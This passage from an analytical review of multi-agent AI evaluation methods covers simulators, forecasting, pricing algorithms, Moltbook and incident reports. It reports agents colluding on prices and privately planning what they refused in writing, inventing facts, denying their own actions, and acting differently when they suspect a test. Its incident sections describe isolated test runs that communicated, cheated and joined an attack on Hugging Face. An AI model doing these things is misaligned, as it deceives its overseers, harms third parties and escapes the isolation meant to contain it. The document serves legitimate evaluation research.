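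The Arena also shows why agreements and prices need separate scores. In an earlier game described by TechCrunch and quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. A count of agreements would include this cartel even though its proposer broke it at once. But $2.14 was 43% above the $1.50 cost, so the undercutting doesn't show that prices had become competitive. In another case, neuronfeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 refused in writing to fix prices while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A grader that read only the emails would have recorded the refusal and missed the plan.

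Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. A similar written rule for "cartel" would make cartel counts easier to compare between models.

### Groups made of one model

Apart from the Arena, most of these experiments used copies of a single model. Such agents can behave more alike than people usually do. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

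Anthropic expects behaviour to vary more in real-world use, where agents will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would. Both expectations are plausible, but these experiments didn't test either.

Using copies of one model can bias different results in different directions. It probably exaggerates failures that occur when all the agents do the same thing at once, such as flooding a job queue. But it may make truces look too easy, since three Mythos 5 agents share an inclination to negotiate. With two models and three agents, there are four possible mixes, so repeating the conflict experiment with 120 episodes of each would take 480 episodes. Comparing the mixes would show whether two Mythos 5 agents still make peace when the third agent is an Opus 4.6 agent that keeps escalating.

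## Comparing simulated results with real ones

Evaluators can treat a simulated result as a forecast about deployment. They record the expected rate of a behaviour, later measure the real rate in the same way, and check whether the forecast was more accurate than a simple guess. Researchers have rarely done this for groups of agents. Most direct comparisons between simulation and reality involve one agent, and the longest record for interacting algorithms comes from pricing software.

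### Reweighting to deployment conditions

The simplest forecast adjusts test results to the mix of conditions expected in deployment. Suppose sellers collude in 10% of runs when they all use the same model and in 2% of runs when their models differ. With equal numbers of each kind of run, the overall rate in the test is 6%. If 80% of the groups in deployment are mixed, the forecast is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

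If each rate comes from 100 runs, this forecast has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. An error in the 80% would also change the forecast, which would be 5.2% if 60% of groups were mixed.

The calculation assumes that each kind of group colludes as often in deployment as in the test. This assumption can fail if the categories leave out something important. For example, same-model groups in deployment may tend to have fewer sellers, and group size affects prices. The "mixed" category is also broad. A group with three copies of one model and one copy of another may behave more like a same-model group than like a group of four different models.

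Reweighting cannot correct for conditions that nobody tested. Suppose 10% of deployed groups include a human seller, but none of the test groups did. The collusion rate in groups with a human seller could be from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be from 3.2% to 13.2%.

Agents and their owners may also adapt. If sellers notice that same-model markets are more profitable, they may switch to the popular model. If the share of mixed groups fell from 80% to 20%, the forecast would rise from 3.6% to 8.4%, even with no change in the rate for each kind of group. Agents that remember earlier rounds may change those rates as well.

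### Forecasting from past traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, one model at a time. The team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, the team applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

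When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. An older test, which used prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, covered some of the same kinds of misbehaviour. For those kinds, the method was right 92% of the time, while the older test was right 54% of the time.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. They did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, where they were more accurate for 8, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours those will be.

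The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

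Some of these differences can be fixed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate tool responses, then had a detector choose which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. The detector mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had access to the original code and records, compared with 11.6% for the basic version. Perfect imitations would score 50%.

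The method is harder to extend to groups because it generates only one reply. Using a recorded market, an evaluator could ask a new seller for its next price and estimate how often it would start a price war. But the recording doesn't include how the other sellers would respond to that price, which determines whether the war lasts.

### Simulated customers and real people

Many tests have a language model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice on the online-shopping tasks in τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. When only the model playing the customer changed, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

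They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks. They chose the tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated customers were evenly spread from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close only because large errors cancelled out:

| Success with simulated customers | Success with American participants |
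|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

Some of the gap in the first row probably comes from how the team selected the tasks. It sorted them using only five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 13% would have no successes in five runs about half the time. New simulated runs would show how much of the gap remains. Selection is a less likely explanation for the second row, because chance would tend to move those tasks' success rates back towards the overall average of about 68%.

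The agent also succeeded less often with American speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Simulated customers predicted its success less accurately for the first group. An evaluation that relies on them could therefore miss that an agent serves some people worse than others.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to be more cooperative and to give more information at once. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

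In a small trial with 50 tasks, a prompt based on these findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits as a simulator more human, but its predictions of the agent's success became less accurate. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, so real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from them.

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) found in *CRM-Agent-Bench* that the choice of simulator mattered much less. They tested six agents separately on 555 business tasks, three times with each of two simulators, for a total of 19,980 runs. Switching simulators changed the agents' average success rates by −0.12 to +1.98 points.

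Switching simulators changed the verdict in 10.1% of matched pairs of runs. But repeating a task with the same simulator changed 7.8% of verdicts, so most of these changes were ordinary variation between runs. This is good evidence that the two simulators are interchangeable for comparing average scores, but it doesn't show that either is realistic, because no people played the customer.

All three studies tested one agent at a time. In a test of interacting agents, the other agents can be the same models that will be deployed, which removes one source of error. But a simulated market still needs customers, and if they are unrealistically patient or predictable, they may affect every seller's behaviour at once.

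### From a simulator to a real home

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a smart-home simulator with a real home, where a camera checked whether the lights had changed. The first tests ran fixed commands without a live agent. The simulator passed all 240 trials. In the real home, every light eventually reached the correct state, but in 42 trials the camera still showed the old state at the first check. In 20 trials, the home's software still reported the old state.

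These delays lasted less than a second, so whether a trial passed depended on when the evaluator checked. A slow lamp is harmless, but in a group, another agent might act on the outdated report before the device catches up. The same kind of delay occurred in 12 of 32 trials in a follow-up with a single live agent.

A second simulator gave the same result as the first in every case that both could evaluate, including trials that failed in the real home. Matching results are therefore weak evidence that simulators are realistic if they share the same simplifications.

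Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which trials would fail in new conditions. Their predictions beat a simpler method in all 11 later sessions, but a table of past results for each device and action did better than both in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. The results also depended on how the software reported changes. At two other sites, the lamps' software waited for the device to confirm each change, and no trial failed because of a premature report. But at one of those sites, the team also measured software that reported changes 50 to 500 milliseconds ahead of the device. The study is stronger evidence for testing in the actual deployment than for any general failure rate.

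### Pricing algorithms in the laboratory and the field

Pricing is one of the few areas where researchers can compare laboratory and field evidence on interacting algorithms. Calvano and colleagues (2020), whose work Garra summarises, had Q-learning algorithms set prices in a repeated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

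A common objection is that this learning takes too long to matter. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and at ten price changes a day, 500,000 rounds would take 137 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then meet rivals it had never trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that most of the high pricing disappeared when this happened.

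The result may also depend on design choices. A basic Q-learning algorithm updates its estimate only for the price it just charged. An algorithm that also calculates what other prices would have earned can learn sooner that undercutting is profitable, which may keep prices closer to the competitive level. Researchers also choose how long the algorithms experiment, how many prices are available and whether demand changes, all of which may differ for real firms.

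#### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes occurred around 2017, which makes this method more credible.

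Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their profits, so the team used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its individual stations. This isolates the software's effect only if the headquarters' decision affected a station's margins through the software alone. If a brand introduced a new loyalty scheme at the same time, for example, the estimate would include the effects of both.

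In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues report that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, they found an increase only if both adopted. They put that increase at 28% in an early working paper.

This pattern fits reduced competition better than the idea that the software just helped each station understand its customers. If better understanding were the cause, stations without competitors and stations that were the only adopter in their market would probably have gained too.

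The field data therefore support the laboratory finding that pricing algorithms can raise prices when they interact, but don't confirm how this happens. The researchers could see prices but not the programs, and they couldn't force a station to cut its price to see how its rival responded. The learning times also make it unlikely that the stations' software learned from scratch as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did.

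*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, raises another possibility, that competitors could coordinate through a shared software supplier. If they did, the higher margins would be weak evidence about algorithms that learn independently. Clark and Ershov conclude that adoption "may have softened competition", and the evidence supports little more than that.

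#### Language models

Language models weaken the objection about learning time, because they can set prices without any training in the market. Fish and colleagues found that their agents quickly reached high prices, and they found similar behaviour in auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided the market between them. A test that checks only for matching prices could therefore miss some forms of collusion.

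The petrol study can't confirm these results, because the software in it became available years before language-model agents did. Anthropic's pricing game has no matching field study either. An online marketplace could provide the data for one by recording when each seller starts using a language model and which model it uses. Researchers could then repeat Assad and colleagues' comparison without guessing which sellers had adopted the software. They would also need the sellers' prompts, since Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases in prompts could change prices substantially.

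### Why plausible agents can make an inaccurate group

Suppose each of 100 sellers will raise its price once enough others have done so. One seller raises its price without waiting for any others, another waits for one other seller, another waits for two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up raising their prices. If a simulation gets 99 sellers right but makes the seller that should wait for one increase wait for two, only the first seller raises its price. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using riots as his example.

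Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, distinguish errors that grow through interaction from errors that make a group converge. If simulated customers all lean slightly towards a model's default opinion, discussion may produce a consensus that real customers would never reach. This error is easy to miss because the same consensus may appear in every run.

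Different kinds of individual behaviour can produce the same group average, so matching a real market's average price doesn't show that the simulated sellers behave realistically. If they don't, the simulation may stop matching the real market when the market's rules change. Reading the transcripts is not a reliable check, because people may mistake a fluent explanation for a sound decision, as Taillandier and colleagues warn.

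Taillandier and colleagues suggest replacing the agents with simple programs that make each choice as often as the agents did but ignore everyone else, though they don't report results from this test. If the same group pattern appears, interaction probably doesn't explain it. The evaluator has to choose a pattern that the replacement could change. In the pricing test, the average price would stay the same by design, but the number of rounds in which all four sellers raise their prices together could change.

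### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave differently if they suspect that a situation is a test. Suppose a seller colludes in 10% of runs when it takes the market to be real, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, the evaluator will measure

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

The rate in a real market could be close to 10%. More runs would make the 2.8% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

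The bias can also go the other way. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma from its training data may defect because that is the textbook answer, but cooperate in an unfamiliar business negotiation.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that tests are easy to identify afterwards, but not that the model noticed while taking them.

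The model's written reasoning is more direct evidence. It explicitly mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. These figures may be too low, because a model can identify a conversation as a likely test without writing that down. Conversations simulated from past traffic differed from real ones by at most a factor of 2.6 on all the team's measures.

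Agents may find group tests especially easy to recognise if the tests resemble famous games, and one suspicious agent can alert the others. An evaluator can check for this by randomly assigning runs to either a bare version of the market or one with realistic company names, product records and interruptions. Comparing runs in which agents mention a test with runs in which they don't is less informative, because the runs may differ in other ways.

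### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest in their 2025 guide multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a *safety factor*, with larger factors for less trustworthy simulations. For example, a simulated failure rate of 2% and a safety factor of 5 would give an estimated failure rate of 10% in deployment.

Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a factor is a simple way to avoid treating a simulation as exact, but it fails when the simulation produces no failures, because any factor times zero is zero. The smart-home simulator had no failures in 240 trials, while the camera recorded 42 in the real home, or 17.5%. When there are no failures in n runs, an evaluator could instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. For 240 trials, that is 1.25%, so reaching the real rate would still require a factor of 14. Multiplying can also produce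 impossible rates, such as 150% from a simulated rate of 30% and a factor of 5.

Choosing the safety factor is also difficult. A factor of 2 would have covered the average error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts, which were off by a factor of 1.75, but not the error for calculator hacking, where the forecast was about 21 times too low. In Seshadri and colleagues' hardest tasks, the simulation overstated the failure rate, so a safety factor would have made the estimate worse.

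A factor for multiplying simulated failure rates is easier to defend if it comes from earlier comparisons between simulated and real failure rates in similar systems. Without such data, it adds a safety margin but doesn't estimate the real rate. Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately stressing the system to find rare failures. This is more useful when the simulation shows no failures, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero.

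### Measuring properties instead of staging games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments with games such as the prisoner's dilemma can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave, because the games are simple and well known and the results depend heavily on wording. An agent may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, in which case its cooperation would give false reassurance about more capable agents.

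The proposal recommends measuring properties such as whether an agent keeps promises when breaking them would benefit it, recognises untrustworthy partners or prefers to end up ahead of others. This requires research both on how each property affects group outcomes and on how strongly a particular agent has it. Evaluators could measure one property with many tasks, some of which might be harder for the agent to recognise as tests.

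This is a promising way to learn why groups succeed or fail, but both kinds of research are difficult. The proposal cites the universalization result from the GovSim fishery as an example of a property that affects outcomes, but Silverio and colleagues later traced most of the benefit of universalization to a number in the prompt.

Measuring a property may be no easier. Ye and colleagues' persona experiments suggest that a single score for an agent's cooperativeness would mean little, because it could depend on whether the prompt was written as prose or as a list. The same agents can also reach different outcomes from different starting points, as the price-matching sellers did.

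Some properties may appear only in how an agent relates to others, so *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later abstract of the proposal, includes "interactive properties". For example, an agent might keep its promises to copies of itself but break promises to strangers. Measuring such properties still requires having agents interact.

The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that a missing or badly defined property could undermine the analysis, and says simulations could help check the analysis's predictions. For example, an evaluator could measure the properties of ten models and use them to predict how often new combinations of those models will collude. The evaluator would then run the new groups and see whether the predictions are closer to the results than a simple alternative, such as the average collusion rate in earlier groups. If they aren't, measuring the properties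 can't yet replace testing the groups directly.

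## Observations and incident reports from live systems

Agents in live systems face situations that nobody scripted. They deal with real customers and real money, and their owners use different models and prompts.

Observations and incident reports from live systems are harder to interpret than experiments. If prices rise after a marketplace admits AI sellers, there may be no similar marketplace without AI sellers to compare it with. If ten agents commit fraud, an observer may not know whether they are ten out of a hundred or ten out of a million. A person may also have told the agents to commit the fraud.

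### Open-world evaluation

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a method that falls between benchmarking and plain observation. In an *open-world evaluation*, an agent attempts a long, real-world task, and evaluators study a few runs closely instead of scoring many automatically. Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations by five features: how open the setting is, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks are used, whether people may help, and whether the verdict depends mainly on reading logs. No single feature is decisive, so a test in a sandbox can still count as open-world.

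People may help the agent because the aim is to find out what it can do at its best. An agent that can build an app but can't pass a CAPTCHA would fail a benchmark, although passing a CAPTCHA has little to do with building one.

For its project, CRUX, the team first asked one agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It took 45 minutes to write and submit a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

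The essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, lists five human interventions and describes only one as avoidable, when the agent couldn't find credentials it already had. The team attributes the other four to Apple's requirements or its own set-up. One of these four interventions followed a harness crash, which a stricter evaluator might count against the agent, since users would face the same crash.

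The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team discovered only when they later reviewed the logs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people intervene, releasing the logs, and considering automated monitoring during the run. They also recommend doing dry runs, reporting costs and stating exactly what the test measures.

One success shows that the task is possible, but is weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds in its only run, its true success rate could still be as low as 5% (the 95% lower confidence bound). Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and say that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models.

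#### What changes with several agents

Human interventions are harder to count in a group of agents. If a person tells one agent where the credentials are and it tells four others, one recorded intervention has helped five agents. Agents can also solve problems for one another that would otherwise need a person, so a group may need less human help simply because it has more members. The log should show which agents received each piece of help and which passed it on.

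Each message also needs a timestamp and a list of recipients. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds the same false figure in three agents' work can't tell whether each agent made it up independently or one made it up and the other two copied it.

The CRUX team told its agent that it was being evaluated, reasoning that completing a task shows the agent can do it, whether or not it knows about the test. This reasoning doesn't apply to questions such as whether agents collude, because agents may behave well only when they think someone is watching.

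### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal, such as raising money for charity. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich), an outside observer's account, describes how the Village grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours. Each goal lasts one to three weeks. The evidence consists of chats, memory files and records of actions, and there is no fixed score.

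One episode shows how a false claim can grow. The agents built a tool to check whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. The agents saved the reply in memory as a sign that the tool was useful and repeated this to others. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

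The records show the steps by which claims became exaggerated, which a final score would not. But they can't show whether working as a group made the exaggeration worse, because no agent did the same job alone. They also can't show how often claims become exaggerated without a count of the claims that stayed accurate.

Counting incidents over time would also be misleading, because incidents could rise sharply without any change in how agents behave. The Village went from 8 agent-hours a day to 216, so a failure that each agent commits at a constant hourly rate would become 27 times as common. The number of possible pairs of agents rose from 6 to 351 and the day got longer, so a failure that each pair commits at a constant hourly rate would become 234 times as common.

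Agents' own accounts are unreliable evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the chat, then denied doing so. Another agent produced the logs, but the agent that had first noticed the message apologised for spreading unverified information.

The organisers also influence what happens in the Village by setting many of the goals, correcting mistakes and using an automatic reminder for idle agents. Kozobarich therefore calls it a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

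### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) separated human decisions from agent decisions much more clearly. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf for a week in December 2025, and nobody could intervene after trading began.

Anthropic ran four parallel copies of a market in which AI agents traded goods for people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the actual goods.

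In the mixed markets, Opus users completed an average of 2.07 more deals than Haiku users (p = 0.001). After accounting for differences between items, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12.

People didn't reliably notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345).

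Random assignment makes this good evidence that the model mattered in these markets. But it doesn't show what would happen if everyone switched to Opus, because of interference between users. A seller's extra dollar comes from a buyer, and Opus users may have made more deals partly by reaching the best offers before Haiku users did.

The totals show no sign that Opus made the whole market busier. The four markets completed 782 transactions, so the three simulated ones averaged about 199, slightly more than the 186 in the real, all-Opus market. But with only two markets of each kind, a permutation test could not produce a two-sided p-value below 0.33.

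Anthropic grouped the data by person when calculating most of its margins of error, because one person's items and preferences are related. This is better than treating every item as independent, but it doesn't fully account for each deal linking two people. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues at one company, and agents working for rival firms might bargain very differently.

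### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at intervals to check the site. Moltbook offers far more data than Project Deal, but much less certainty about who is acting.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days for *Form Without Function*. They found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to discussions they had started. Reciprocity, a measure of how often agents respond to those who respond to them, was 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

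*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found reciprocity of only 1.09% in the first 14 days. The study covered all 226,938 posts from that period, but complete comment threads made up only 11.6% of all comments. An exchange looks one-sided when replies are missing from the data, so the reciprocity figure may be too low. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some replies deep in long discussions, though they collected 7,243 busy discussions again to reduce the problem.

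#### Separating people from agents

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of independent participants. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and journalists who found that people could post as any agent.

To separate human from automated activity, Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the time between its posts by the average time. Li treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.0. The other 82% of the 55,932 agents had too few posts to classify, so Li classified fewer than 3% of all agents as autonomous.

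*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that posting on the minute, day and night, is strong evidence of automation, but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove a person is involved. An agent's posting may be irregular because it replies to mentions, runs out of tokens, decides not to post or stops when its owner's laptop shuts down.

A single interruption can change the classification. If an agent posts exactly every four hours for five days, except for one 44-hour break, its score is above 1.3. It would then count as human-influenced unless the analyst removed the break.

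Li's main check on the method uses a shutdown of Moltbook that lasted about 44 hours. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so a quick return shows that the owner was attentive, not that the owner wrote or requested the posts. Li also acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on.

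*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) adds other warning signs, such as few posts between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern Time and gaps of more than 12 hours. These signs can miss an owner in Asia who posts during the American night, and can wrongly flag an automated agent on a laptop that stops whenever its owner goes to bed.

People can also influence agents in more than one way. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. So an agent can post automatically, in its own words, and still be carrying out a person's plan. Posting times don't show who wrote that plan. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity is prompted by humans and how much is autonomous, and the weaknesses of the timing methods support that view.

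Researchers can learn more by adding their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed agents with known configurations on Moltbook for a week. Even then, the researchers sometimes had to intervene manually and couldn't count the effective sessions exactly. A similar study could run some agents automatically and prompt others by hand, then check how often Li's method tells the two groups apart.

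### When separate test runs communicate

Evaluators can also lose track of which agents are influencing each other in their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

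Some agents given the same task formed teams to solve it or cheat on it. When repeated runs share answers, their success rate doesn't show how reliably an agent can do the task. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 runs, one agent finds a shortcut and passes it to 399 others, and only those 400 succeed. The success rate is 40%, and the usual formula, which assumes the runs are independent, gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. But all the successes came from one discovery, and agents in another 1,000 runs might never find the shortcut.

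OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of a shared service before these runs, which erased messages left by earlier agents. Agents began communicating again within about two days. Resetting shared systems between runs is therefore not enough to isolate agents if they can also reach one another during a run.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on the denominator. It was about 58% of the agents that communicated and over 90% of those active on their main message board at the height of the attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, it was about 2% of them. None of these figures is the probability that an isolated agent would attack, because the agents influenced one another.

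#### How much the investigation could see

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion or of contact with the message board. The transcripts are useful for describing the agents that participated, but not for learning how they differed from agents that stayed out.

METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimates from this that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents made errors, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. The analysis also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The counts and original messages therefore deserve more confidence than the summaries of what agents were thinking.

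#### A smaller case

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found links between its own test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One agent left material online that agents in later runs found and used.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
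|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |

AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. Fisher's exact test on the table gives about a 2% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, but that figure isn't valid here because the test assumes the runs were independent. Mythos 5 may be more prone to such behaviour, or its later agents may have been more likely to encounter what an earlier one had left.

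Runs can affect one another without any misconduct. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses web-search tests by Anthropic in which commercial websites automatically turned agents' searches into public pages. Later agents found some of these pages. Such pages accumulate, so a model tested last may find more of them than a model tested first. Testing models in a random, interleaved order would make the comparison fairer, though the runs would still not be independent.

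Evaluators can also give each run a unique, meaningless code word and search the other runs' logs for it. A match shows that the runs are connected, but finding no match doesn't prove they are isolated, because agents may pass on information without the code word.

### What one case can establish

A single well-documented case can disprove a claim that something is impossible, such as communication between agents in separate runs.

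A single case can't show how common the behaviour is. If 50 laboratories run similar tests and only the one with an incident publishes a report, readers see one incident in one laboratory instead of one in 50. Silence from the others is weak evidence that nothing happened, since they may not have looked closely. AISI found its incident through general security monitoring, not monitoring designed for the evaluation. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

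Causes are also hard to identify, because several possible ones are usually present at once. AISI's agents had open internet access and reduced safeguards, and a faulty prompt made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. Individual runs can still rule out some explanations. In some runs, agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt wasn't necessary for the behaviour. It may still have made it more likely.

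The influence of agents on one another is even harder to isolate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, suggests that OpenAI's agents made one another's misbehaviour worse. Some agents did cite their peers' actions as a reason to continue. But Anderson also notes that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the others, so those agents might have behaved worse than average even alone.

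The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Evaluators could test group influence directly by randomly deciding which groups can communicate in a sealed copy of the environment.

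### Giving a live system a comparison group

Operators of live systems can sometimes build a similar comparison into an ordinary update. Moltbook's operators did not do so when they changed the instructions that agents follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to identify six changes, and found that daily posts halved after a redesign at the start of March. The timing suggests that the redesign caused the drop, but the new instructions applied across the whole platform, so other factors, such as fading public interest, could explain some of it.

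A *staggered rollout* introduces a change to different groups at different times. If the order is random, groups still waiting for the change show what would probably have happened without it. Suppose an operator starts hiding rivals' prices in some marketplaces and measures the collusion index from the pricing test:

| Marketplaces | Index before | Index after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' prices now hidden | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
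| Still waiting | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 |

The estimated effect is −0.20 − (−0.08) = −0.12. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given −0.20, because prices were falling anyway.

To limit interference, the operator should randomise whole groups that have little contact with one another. Giving different instructions to different Moltbook communities wouldn't be enough if agents posted in several of them. Parallel markets like those in Project Deal avoid this problem, but take more work to set up.

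Randomising the *share* of agents that receive a change can also separate individual from group effects. An operator might give a better model to no agents in some marketplaces, half the agents in others and all of them in the rest. Comparing agents within the half-upgraded marketplaces shows the advantage of having the better model when others don't, while comparing the fully upgraded marketplaces with those that got no upgrade shows the effect of upgrading everyone.

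As with runs, the number of groups matters more than the number of agents in them. Six marketplaces that switch one at a time can do so in 720 possible orders, which is enough for a useful permutation test, while two marketplaces have only two possible orders, however many agents each contains. The analysis should also allow for agents that remember the old rules for a while, which can delay the effects, and for owners who move their agents to another marketplace to avoid the new rules.

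Even a good rollout is unlikely to measure rare disasters, just as a few clean test runs can't rule them out. But starting with a few marketplaces limits the damage from a failure, as long as the operator is monitoring them and can reverse the change.

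## Reviews of published evaluations and proposed reporting rules

Few published evaluations of interacting agents measure collusion. In a survey that began with 500 Google Scholar results, 26 of the 32 papers that tested groups of language-model agents measured miscoordination, and 5 measured collusion. All five used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players belong to secret teams and are supposed to deceive one another. A high score therefore shows that agents can collude, but not that they would do so elsewhere. Three papers measured persuasion, one measured autonomy and one measured AI research. The papers did not measure most of the other dangers that AI developers' safety policies address.

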